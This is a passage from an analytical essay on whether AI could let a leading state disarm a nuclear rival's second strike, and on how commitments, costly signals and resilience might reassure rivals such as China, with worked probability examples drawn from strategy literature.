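Fearon compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government fighting for its survival will usually accept more risk than a leading state that only wants to rule it.

### Finding every weapon at once

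Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, wrote about AI and deterrence for *Foreign Affairs* in 2025. In an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours, they described three ways to defeat a second strike. The leader could destroy the rival's whole arsenal, disable the networks that carry its launch orders, or shoot down whatever it launched.

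To destroy the arsenal, the leader would have to find and hit every submarine, missile truck and bomber at almost the same moment. Seawater blocks radar, and nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. A single submarine that escaped could carry as many as 200 warheads.

Fearon's strongest point is that nobody can rehearse such an attack. It would depend on thousands of uncertain steps involving sensors, missiles and people, and the leader could test them together only by starting the war. AI could run better simulations, but these would rest on guesses about an enemy trying to hide. The leader therefore couldn't reliably estimate its chance of success, let alone know it was close to 100 percent. Cyberattacks have the same problem, because testing malware on a rival's real launch network might look like the start of a war.

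The rival can also make the search harder at little cost, with decoys, netting over roads and trucks that move at night. *Hide and Seek*, an MIT thesis, estimated that tracking mobile launchers by radar would take at least 50 satellites and a few hundred billion dollars. It concluded that cheap countermeasures, some already available, would probably keep the launchers safe. AI may also help the side that hides. The researcher Edward Geist expects it to be a "fog of war machine" that improves military deception, according to Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*.

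If new sensors made submarines easy to find in the oceans, Russia and China could move theirs into Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where no enemy navy could follow. They could also protect their launch orders by disconnecting the most important systems from outside networks and using codes printed on paper. An attacker who cut communications might still face retaliation. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister that may order it. The commander opens the letter after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country.

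### Ways round a missile shield

Missiles take about 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China. In that time, a shield has to tell real warheads from decoys and hit the real ones as they travel at 20 times the speed of sound. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's.

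Orbiting interceptors could hit a missile while it was still climbing, but most would be over the wrong part of the planet when it launched. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay that is otherwise fairly pessimistic about deterrence, estimates that it would take more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably destroy one North Korean Hwasong-18.

Even a perfect shield would stop only missiles. Fearon points out that smugglers get huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and a state could smuggle in small nuclear devices the same way. It could also send an underwater drone into a port. Russia is already developing Poseidon, a long-range nuclear torpedo, partly because it fears American missile defences.

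Fearon admits that these defences would fail against an AI that could control the minds of generals. But he complains that if people can assume that AI has any power physics allows, the only sensible policy is to destroy all AI research immediately. That complaint is reasonable for some of the literature, but the best arguments against him rely on satellites, drones and interceptors that engineers already know roughly how to build.

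### Many uneven steps

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, gives a different reason to doubt that any state will gain a decisive lead. He expects superintelligence to come through many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. He also expects many gains to take years to become real advantages, because scientists will still have to check discoveries and factories will still have to make things. If so, the leader would have no single moment when it could impose its will on everyone.

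Most reports suggest that Chinese experts also see the competition as gradual and think that using AI matters as much as having the best model. Mazarr accepts that this could change if a sharp threshold appeared.

The argument is right about factories, but gradual progress isn't necessarily slow. The speed-up that METR found at Anthropic could be smooth and still be too fast for a defence ministry to keep up with. Uneven progress doesn't always protect the rival either, because a leader can disarm an enemy without being ahead in medicine or economic planning. If AI improved submarine detection first, deterrence could fail while the leader's AI was still unimpressive in most fields.

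### The case that AI could disarm a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang warn that a state might race towards a "strategic monopoly". They think a state that alone had superintelligence might be as overwhelming as the conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Mazarr objects that they don't explain precisely how this would upset the balance of power. Other writers have tried to explain it.

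States have traditionally protected their nuclear weapons by hiding them or putting them in reinforced silos. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argues that more accurate weapons have made silos less safe and that better remote sensing has made hiding harder. Both trends began before today's AI. Hiding has failed before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. Winter-Levy doubts that it could ever have caught them all.

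*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed case that AI could undermine nuclear deterrence. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks the cost of missile defense has protected nuclear arsenals more than physics has. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the country building the shield goes bankrupt first. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the rival building the missiles has no such AI, the rival goes bankrupt first.

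The savings would come from automating engineering and paperwork. At two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, research and administration make up roughly half to two-thirds of spending. But eliminating all of that would make a rocket only two or three times cheaper, and an interceptor has to become ten times cheaper just to match the missile's cost. Production costs would have to fall steeply too. Pimpale thinks they could, because many components are expensive mainly because of the design and testing behind them. A device that satellites use to navigate by the stars can cost over $100,000 even though its parts are worth a few thousand.

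Pimpale's 2026 study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, describes how the attack might work. It would come without warning in peacetime, when Russian and Chinese missile trucks are in their garrisons and most submarines are in port. Missiles fired from submarines near the coast would land in under ten minutes, while the rival's leaders would need more than fifteen to assess the attack and order a response. Radar and laser satellites would look for the few submarines at sea, and underwater drones would follow them. About 100,000 interceptors in orbit would intercept any missiles that survived.

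Pimpale estimates that a state could build all this two to five years after gaining a large enough lead in AI, which he expects no earlier than the mid-2030s. That lead could come sooner if AI keeps accelerating. The two-to-five-year estimate is a judgment, because much of the information needed to calculate it is secret. The United States would also start from a very low base, since each of its 44 interceptors has only about a 55 percent chance of hitting its target.

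### How reliable a first strike must be

Fearon and Pimpale disagree about engineering, but also about how much risk a leader would take. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formula for the second question. A first strike pays only if the prize, V, satisfies

V ≥ [I + (1 − π)D] / π

where π is the chance that the strike prevents retaliation, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is the cost of the strike itself. The more damage retaliation would do, the larger the prize must be. The paper then says that no such threat restrains the winner of an AGI race, since AGI would bring complete domination. But that assumes the very thing Fearon disputes.

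Suppose a rival has 300 warheads, about half as many as China has, and the leader's shield stops 99 percent of them. If the rival launches them all, three get through on average. If each interception is independent, the chance that none gets through is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. To have a 99 percent chance of losing no city, the leader would need a shield that missed only about one warhead in 30,000.

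The figures change greatly if the leader destroys most of the warheads first. The last column leaves out the cost of the strike and counts all retaliation as equally bad.

| Warheads that survive the first strike | Average number that get through | Chance that none gets through | Smallest prize that justifies the strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 19 times the damage from retaliation |
| 200 (one fully loaded submarine) | 2 | 13% | 6.5 times |
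| 30 | 0.3 | 74% | 35% of the damage |
| 3 | 0.03 | 97% | 3% of the damage |

A leader that can both strike first and defend against missiles does not need either ability to be perfect, because its defenses only have to stop the missiles that survive the strike. This is a serious problem for Fearon, who mostly considers the two separately. But surviving missiles tend to come in groups, because one submarine carries many. A strike that destroys every launcher except one submarine may leave the leader hardly better off than before.

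The table's figures also hold only if the leader knows its shield works. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a hidden flaw that makes the shield useless, such as a decoy that fools every interceptor in the same way. With three surviving warheads, the chance of escaping retaliation falls from 97 to 87 percent. Buying more interceptors could never raise it above 90 percent as long as any warhead survived, so the prize would have to be worth at least a ninth of the damage to justify the risk.

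Winter-Levy describes two schools of thought on whether a government would accept a 10 percent chance of losing cities. Most academic theorists think that destroying 90 percent of a large arsenal is pointless, because the remaining 10 percent would still be devastating. American policy has long favoured "damage limitation", which treats losing two cities as very different from losing twenty. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* reports that optimists expect even a vulnerable arsenal to deter strongly.

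History partly supports this view. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union, partly because its leaders thought the public would not tolerate it. But those leaders weren't afraid that a rival was about to gain superintelligence. Pimpale adds that more accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands. Some leaders would be more willing to consider a strike with that lower death toll.

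A leader might also exploit its advantage without firing, by announcing that it could disarm its rival and then demanding concessions. But the system would be untested, and the rival's doubts about whether it worked would make the rival less willing to give in.

### Whether the rival can adapt in time

Winter-Levy thinks much depends on whether AI threatens an arsenal faster than its owner can protect it. Ordinary military programmes are very slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) cites the first Columbia-class submarine, which the United States began building in 2020 and expects to finish in 2031. The class is supposed to serve until late in the century.

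*AI and International Security*, a 2026 OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, describes a scenario in which, by 2030, AI makes submarine detection advance ten times faster. Ten years later, detection would have made a century of progress at the old rate, and the last Columbia-class submarine would be obsolete before its first patrol.

That is a thought experiment, and sensors still have to work through seawater. A rival also has quicker options than designing a new submarine. It could send its missile trucks out of their garrisons within days and keep more of its existing submarines at sea. Decoys and tunnels would take longer, but they don't require advanced AI. Fetter and Sankaran (2024) note in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability* that the technologies that expose mobile weapons might also improve deception, communications and warning of an attack.

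Pimpale replies that a leader with better AI could answer each countermeasure faster than the rival could invent the next. This is plausible for software but less so for physical objects. If the rival builds another thousand decoys, the leader has to find them all, and it can't be sure it has found every one.

The rival also has to notice the danger. It would almost certainly notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit, and would probably have years to respond. But the leader might use AI to get more out of data its satellites already collect, and Winter-Levy warns that other states might not know about such a breakthrough. The rival could then start responding only after a spy reported it or the rival happened to guess.

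Rushing to protect a nuclear deterrent creates its own dangers. A government that fears a surprise attack may let junior officers launch missiles, or plan to launch as soon as its radars show an attack. Either would make retaliation more certain but also increase the risk of accidental war.

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* predicts that nuclear weapons will mainly buy time, which helps only states that can use the time to compete in AI. China probably could, because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no ability to compete in AI. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. This complicates Fearon's argument, because North Korea is his best example of a weak state that nuclear weapons protect, and it could be among the first to lose that protection.

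### What is left for other commitments

If Fearon is right, cities are a better hostage than anything else a leader could offer. Economic growth doesn't make the people in them less valuable to the leader, and the penalty doesn't depend on a host country that might be too frightened to carry it out. The leader also can't move its cities out of danger before it breaks its word, whereas it could bring its most important AI work home.

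Other commitments would then matter mainly for acts too small for a rival to risk nuclear war over. Fearon accepts that AI could help a state seize marginal territory, even from a nuclear power, and break into military networks. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* describes a leader that makes one limited demand after another, none of them worth a nuclear war, until the rival has little left to defend. Pledges, escrow and chip licences might work better against such demands than against an attempt at total domination, because each prize is smaller.

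States without nuclear weapons would need much more. Only nine countries have them, so the other 184 members of the United Nations have no second strike of their own. Some have a nuclear ally, but that doesn't help if the ally is the state they fear, as the United States could be for Japan. These countries would have to rely on the weaker hostages, find another protector or build nuclear weapons themselves.

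If Fearon is wrong and nuclear retaliation, the oldest hostage, no longer restrains a leader, the weaker hostages will probably fail too. A leader that could prevent nuclear retaliation by China would have little reason to fear an Emirati power switch or a Dutch embargo. In a 2025 commentary for LawAI, Goldstein and Salib expect countries to take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate if AGI threatens it.

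The leader could promise to leave its own cities exposed to retaliation, as the United States and the Soviet Union did under the ABM Treaty. It might accept limits on interceptors, submarine-tracking drones and the satellites that guide them. Pimpale doubts that a leader would sign and argues that only the weaker side would gain. But the leader would gain too if the treaty prevented an attack on it before its lead became decisive. Rivals could count interceptors in orbit with their own telescopes and radars, but would find it much harder to check whether the leader had written software that could locate submarines in ordinary satellite data.

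## Whether a rival would be reassured, and what the leader would give up

A rival that can't fully check a leader's promises may still decide that living with the risk is better than war. Patell and Guest point out that a commitment therefore only has to reduce the rival's fear, not remove it.

A numerical example extends their verbal argument. Suppose the rival waits if its expected loss from waiting is no greater than its loss from war. The expected loss from waiting is the chance that the leader gains a decisive lead, times the chance that the leader would then exploit it, times what the rival would lose if it did. If those chances are 0.3 and 0.5, and the rival would lose 100 if exploited and 20 in a war, its expected loss from waiting is 15, so it waits. If breakthroughs raise the first chance to 0.6, the expected loss rises to 30 and the rival attacks, even though the leader's intentions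 haven't changed.

Different commitments work on different parts of this sum. The table starts from the dangerous case and changes one number at a time.

| What the rival estimates | Now | Needed for it to wait | Commitments that could change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a decisive lead | 0.6 | 0.4 | Giving up capabilities; training caps enforced by chips |
| Chance that the leader would exploit it | 0.5 | 0.33 | Pledges, laws, trade, chips placed abroad, foreign-held keys |
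| Rival's loss if the leader does | 100 | 67 | Resident observers, who may warn the rival in time to fight |
| Rival's loss from attacking now | 20 | 30 | Shares in AI companies and shared technology, which a war would forfeit |

Small changes can also add up. If one commitment lowers the chance of a decisive lead from 0.6 to 0.5 and another lowers the chance of exploitation from 0.5 to 0.4, the expected loss from waiting falls to 20, and the rival waits.

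This is much easier than what the pessimists require, but the difficulty depends on how bad the rival thinks domination would be. If the rival puts the loss at 1,000 instead of 100, and the chance of a decisive lead is 60 percent, it can tolerate only about a 3 percent chance of exploitation.

### How states learn to trust each other

Some scholars doubt that governments weigh chances like this. Offensive realists think that states compete for power because they can never be sure of each other's intentions, so they expect a government to assume the worst. Kydd (2000) replied in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that a state can show good intentions by taking a risk that a hostile state would refuse.

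In *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes (2020) set out a version of Kydd's model with simple numbers. Two states meet twice, and each time they choose simultaneously whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, a benign state gets 2 and a hostile one gets 1. If only one cooperates, it loses 1, and the other gets 1 if it is benign or 2 if it is hostile. If neither cooperates, both get nothing. The stakes differ between the two meetings, and each state sees the other's first choice before making its second.

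If two states met only once, a benign one would cooperate only if it thought the other was at least as likely to be benign as hostile. Suppose it puts the chance that the other is benign at just 20 percent. Given the payoffs, two meetings can still build trust if the first matters 40 to 67 percent as much as the second. If the first matters less than that, a hostile state will also cooperate in it, so that it can exploit the other when the stakes are higher. If it matters more, a benign state won't risk cooperating first.

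This avoids the problem with sunk costs. A hostile state will spend money to look friendly, but it loses more than a benign state does when it passes up a real chance to exploit somebody, because only the hostile state wanted that chance. Kydd's main case is Mikhail Gorbachev, who announced in December 1988 that the Soviet Union would cut its forces by half a million troops and pull several tank divisions out of Eastern Europe. A government that still hoped to invade Western Europe would have found these steps very hard to take.

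A leading AI state could do something similar with abilities it already has, for example by holding back a system that could break into its rival's networks. *Before parity*, a 2026 essay in China Books Review, proposes a "defensive catch-up period" whenever a model crosses an agreed threshold above the current state of the art. Other countries could presumably use the time to repair their systems. China would promise to allow the same period if one of its models overtook the American ones.

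But the model becomes less encouraging as trust falls. If each state sees only a 1 percent chance that the other is benign, the first meeting must matter between 2.00 and 2.04 percent as much as the second for reassurance to work. Some workable range always remains, which is Kydd's answer to the offensive realists, but no diplomat could set the stakes that precisely. The model also lets a benign state protect itself at the second meeting by refusing to cooperate. A rival facing a decisive advantage could not protect itself this way, so the two sides would have to finish building trust before the leader gained that advantage.

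Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory. Players identified each other best at intermediate stakes, as it predicted, but they cooperated much less often than it predicted. Even the best signals left them with considerable doubt. Low initial trust also did far more harm than in the model, where players can always compensate by choosing smaller stakes for the first meeting.

*Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (Quek 2016) found a similar problem in randomised experiments on sunk costs. Senders and receivers treated the costs of signals differently, and receivers did not respond as senders expected. Quek later observed that policymakers rarely mention sunk costs as a reason for what they do.

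All of these players were in games where nothing like a country's survival was at stake. A defence ministry would study a signal for longer and would probably be more suspicious. Before spending anything, a leader should therefore ask its rival's officials what would reassure them. Patell and Guest think regular diplomacy could help, because the leader would learn whether the rival believed its promises and whether it was considering an attack.

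### What Beijing seems to fear

Chinese experts who write for foreign readers describe American AI policy as increasingly hostile, but rarely as a plan for domination. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) collects essays from a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao, the centre's deputy director, complains that talk of "winning the AI race" now dominates many policy debates in Washington, and that Americans increasingly justify export controls and investment restrictions on national security grounds. Xiao also worries that governments will mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

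Sun, a fellow at the same centre, thinks the lack of trust rules out much openness about nuclear weapons in the near term. Sun would instead build on the 2024 statement about human control of nuclear weapons, first asking Britain, France and Russia to join and then extending it to other strategic weapons. A third contributor, Lu, expects AGI to reshape the distribution of power between states.

Since October 2019, their centre has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. There has been less official contact. The two governments held their first meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and in May 2026 their leaders agreed in Beijing to start a new dialogue.

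American researchers mostly find that China is not staking everything on AGI. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that AGI is rising among Beijing's priorities but does not guide Chinese AI work the way it guides Silicon Valley's. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* draws a similar contrast with the American focus on AGI. The Chinese scholar Di, in *China's AI Strategy*, expects cut-throat competition with the United States but thinks the outcome may depend on third countries, whose markets and data both sides are trying to win.

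Mueller, in Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first because it expects to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case, attacking American laboratories would destroy what China hoped to copy. Mueller adds that Chinese leaders may doubt Washington's ability to control an AGI built by a private company. That doubt could make them less afraid of American domination, but it would also make an American promise less reassuring.

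If these accounts are right, Beijing currently sees little chance of a decisive American lead and may be willing to wait without any guarantee. It seems much less relaxed about American intentions. A visible breakthrough could sharply raise its estimate of that chance, leaving little time to change its mind about those intentions. Most of this evidence dates from before November 2026, when METR reported how much faster Anthropic's models were improving. Essays in English may also reveal little about what Chinese military planners think.

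Americans disagree about whether China would want an agreement. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish think tank, thinks China strongly favours arms control for AI because China is behind in several critical areas and intends to cheat. *Before parity* draws the opposite conclusion from the Soviet Union's behaviour in the nuclear age, and expects no credible talks on control until China has comparable AI. The new dialogue can't settle this yet, because China would agree to talk whether it wanted an agreement or was playing for time.

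### Reassurance can invite an attack

Many guarantees work by leaving the leader exposed to punishment, which also makes it easier to attack. Mueller's rule is that a state can't maximise both the protection that deters its rival and the vulnerability that reassures that rival. Openness has the same drawback, because inspections that reveal where the leader keeps its chips also show the rival where to attack.

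The arithmetic above assumed that an attack would certainly stop the leader. Suppose it has an even chance of working, so that attacking removes half of the expected loss. In the dangerous case, war would then lose the rival 20 and avoid an expected loss of 15, so the rival would wait. Suppose the leader then moves its data centres to exposed sites as a gesture of goodwill. The rival lowers its estimate of exploitation from 0.5 to 0.4, but an attack now has a 90 percent chance of working. Attacking would avoid an expected loss of 21.6, which is more than the 20 lost in a war, so the gesture leads the rival to attack.

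Mueller doubts that the United States could easily make itself this vulnerable, because its AI industry is large, has plenty of backup capacity and is mostly privately owned. Vulnerability reassures a rival only if the rival believes it could do enough damage to deter the leader from breaking its commitments.

Some protective measures don't involve this trade-off. Backup power and spare capacity help a data centre survive an attack but give the leader little it could use against others. Better methods of tracing cyberattacks are useful whatever the leader intends. Mueller suggests that even an international AI project that excluded China might reassure the Chinese government, if it expected America's partners to restrain the United States.

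### What a promise gives away

A commitment can also reveal that the leader expects to become very powerful. In the safer case, the rival puts the chance of a decisive lead at 0.3 and the chance that the leader would exploit it at 0.5, so it waits. The leader then announces strict rules for AI-derived superweapons. The rival lowers its estimate of exploitation to 0.35, but it also wonders why the leader would need such rules, and doubles its estimate of a decisive lead to 0.6. Its expected loss from waiting rises from 15 to 21, and it attacks.

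Patell and Guest reply that a new rule about AI weapons is only weak evidence of a decisive lead, since it could just as easily mean that the leader expects an ordinary new weapon. That is fair for a change in Pentagon procedure, but less convincing for a step as drastic as sending a third of the country's AI chips abroad, which a government would hardly take for an ordinary weapon. A leader could reveal less by making its promises early, while a decisive lead still looked remote, and by treating them as routine.

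The leading state could also stop exaggerating what AI will do. Mueller advises it not to oversell AGI's military potential to a nervous rival. Of all the measures, this one would require the leader to give up the least, but the American government can't do much about the exaggeration alone, because AI companies attract investment by promising enormous breakthroughs.

The ability to bind itself may also expose a leader to extortion. A government that can't make binding promises has a good excuse for refusing demands for them, but it loses that excuse once a chip or treaty can make a promise binding. China might begin by asking for a guarantee of its sovereignty and then ask for a binding limit on American arms sales to Taiwan. Patell and Guest recognise this danger and want researchers to concentrate on mechanisms that suit reasonable demands, such as respect for sovereignty, and would be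 of little use for enforcing others. Agreeing to let a foreign party control a power switch doesn't meet that standard, because that party could use the switch in any dispute.

Allies might worry too. If the United States promised not to use its most powerful AI against China, Japan could reasonably ask whether the promise would still hold if China attacked Japan. Washington could exempt the defence of its allies, but a rival would then worry about how broadly a future president might read the exemption. Washington would probably have to make the exemption anyway, because an ally that felt abandoned might build nuclear weapons.

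The National Institute for Public Policy objects that any agreement would bind only one side. It expects American companies to obey the rules because American courts enforce treaties, and Chinese officials to make sure Chinese companies break them. It compares the evasion it expects from China with Germany's evasion of the Versailles Treaty after the First World War and with Soviet conduct under nuclear agreements.

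The Soviet Union did cheat, as the Krasnoyarsk radar showed, but the objection applies more to some commitments than to others. A shared limit on computing power would hurt an honest leader if its rival secretly exceeded the limit. A promise to respect other countries' sovereignty doesn't slow the leader's research, so a rival gains little by breaking its own version of the promise while it is still behind. The leader's promise would put it at a disadvantage only if the rival later overtook it while it was still bound.

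### Promises attached to threats

Leaders usually combine reassurance with threats. The United States, for example, warns China of consequences if it attacks Taiwan or evades export controls. The Watson Institute's *Damned If They Do, Damned If They Don't* (2024) summarises a study in which the political scientist Reid Pauly uses the negotiations over Iran's nuclear programme to explain why such threats often fail.

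The cause is the tension between credible threats and credible assurances, which Pauly calls the assurance dilemma. According to *The True Sources of Coercive Leverage*, the conclusion of Pauly's book, a successful coercer has to make its threat and its assurance credible at the same time.

A leading AI state would have to send several messages at once. *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, a Toda Peace Institute policy brief by Pauly, distinguishes an assurance that a state means its rival no harm from a promise not to harm the rival if it obeys. A promise to defend an ally is a third kind of message. Washington might want to tell Beijing that it will never use AI to dominate China, that it will relax chip controls if China changes its behaviour, and that it will fight if China attacks Taiwan. Chinese officials could easily take the conditional offer and the threat as evidence against the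 first assurance.

Pauly's brief treats reassurance as a complement to deterrent threats, not a replacement for them, because a rival has no reason to hold back if it expects an attack either way. On that view, an American government that wants to protect Taiwan has its own reason to convince China that it will be safe if it leaves Taiwan alone.

The leader's past behaviour will affect whether a rival is reassured. Mueller expects foreign governments to trust actions over words, and to notice whatever confirms their suspicions. *AI and Grand Strategy*, a CSIS paper by the political scientists Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen, describes overseas raids and threats of land grabs in the first year of President Trump's second term. Any AI guarantee from the same government would have to overcome that record.

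### Restraint, sabotage or resilience

Lonergan and Jensen recommend "restraint" across the whole of American foreign policy. They want the United States to take on fewer military commitments, trade more and rely less on punitive economic measures. They think China's pursuit of AI dominance does not threaten America's survival, because Russia is in relative decline and American nuclear weapons deter an attack. Such a policy could make a rival less afraid that the United States would exploit a lead, but a later president could reverse it. Lonergan and Jensen also favour lighter regulation and heavy investment in American AI, which could make a decisive lead more likely.

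The sabotage scheme in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) does not depend on good intentions, so a rival never has to decide whether to trust the winner of the race. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr objects that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr also argues that because there is no obvious point at which to attack, each side would watch the other with growing paranoia. Mazarr adds that the threat of sabotage could even speed up the race, because a state that reached superintelligence before the sabotage began could prevent it.

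AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) adds that the scheme works only if states can see each other's progress, which is harder than its designers admit. Pauly's dilemma also applies. A leader will slow down under threat only if it believes that doing so will end the sabotage, but a rival that can't see inside the leader's laboratories may keep attacking to be safe. So even a strategy that starts from distrust needs the rival to promise credibly that it will stop the sabotage if the leader slows down.

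Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. China might see this as a poor bargain if it is behind, since it would give up its main way of stopping an American lead. But it would get some protection in return. CNAS's recommendations include an exercise to test how the United States might stop China from developing AGI, and preparations to steal the technology if China gets it first.

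Mazarr concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, and puts more weight on resilience. The United States would disperse and defend its data centres, keep enough spare capacity to recover from an attack, and make sure it could always retaliate. It would also keep investing in AI so it never fell far behind. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly proposes that the United States prepare for whatever happens on the way to AGI, without trying to win the race or slow it. The United States would strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons.

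These strategies conflict because sabotage can deter a leader only if its data centres are fairly easy to disrupt, while resilience is supposed to make disruption pointless. But a state can start building resilience at once, without negotiating with or trusting anybody. In the arithmetic used here, halving an attack's chance of success does as much to prevent the attack as halving the chance that the leader would exploit its lead.

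But resilience does not make the leader less frightening. The rival holds back only because an attack would probably fail, and it still has every reason to race, spy or look for a better way to attack. Suppose an attack has an even chance of working, and the chance of a decisive lead rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Attacking now would spare the rival an expected loss of 22.5 and cause it a loss of 20, so it attacks despite the leader's defences. If a guarantee cut the chance of exploitation from 0.5 to 0.4, attacking would avoid an expected loss of only 18, and the rival would wait.
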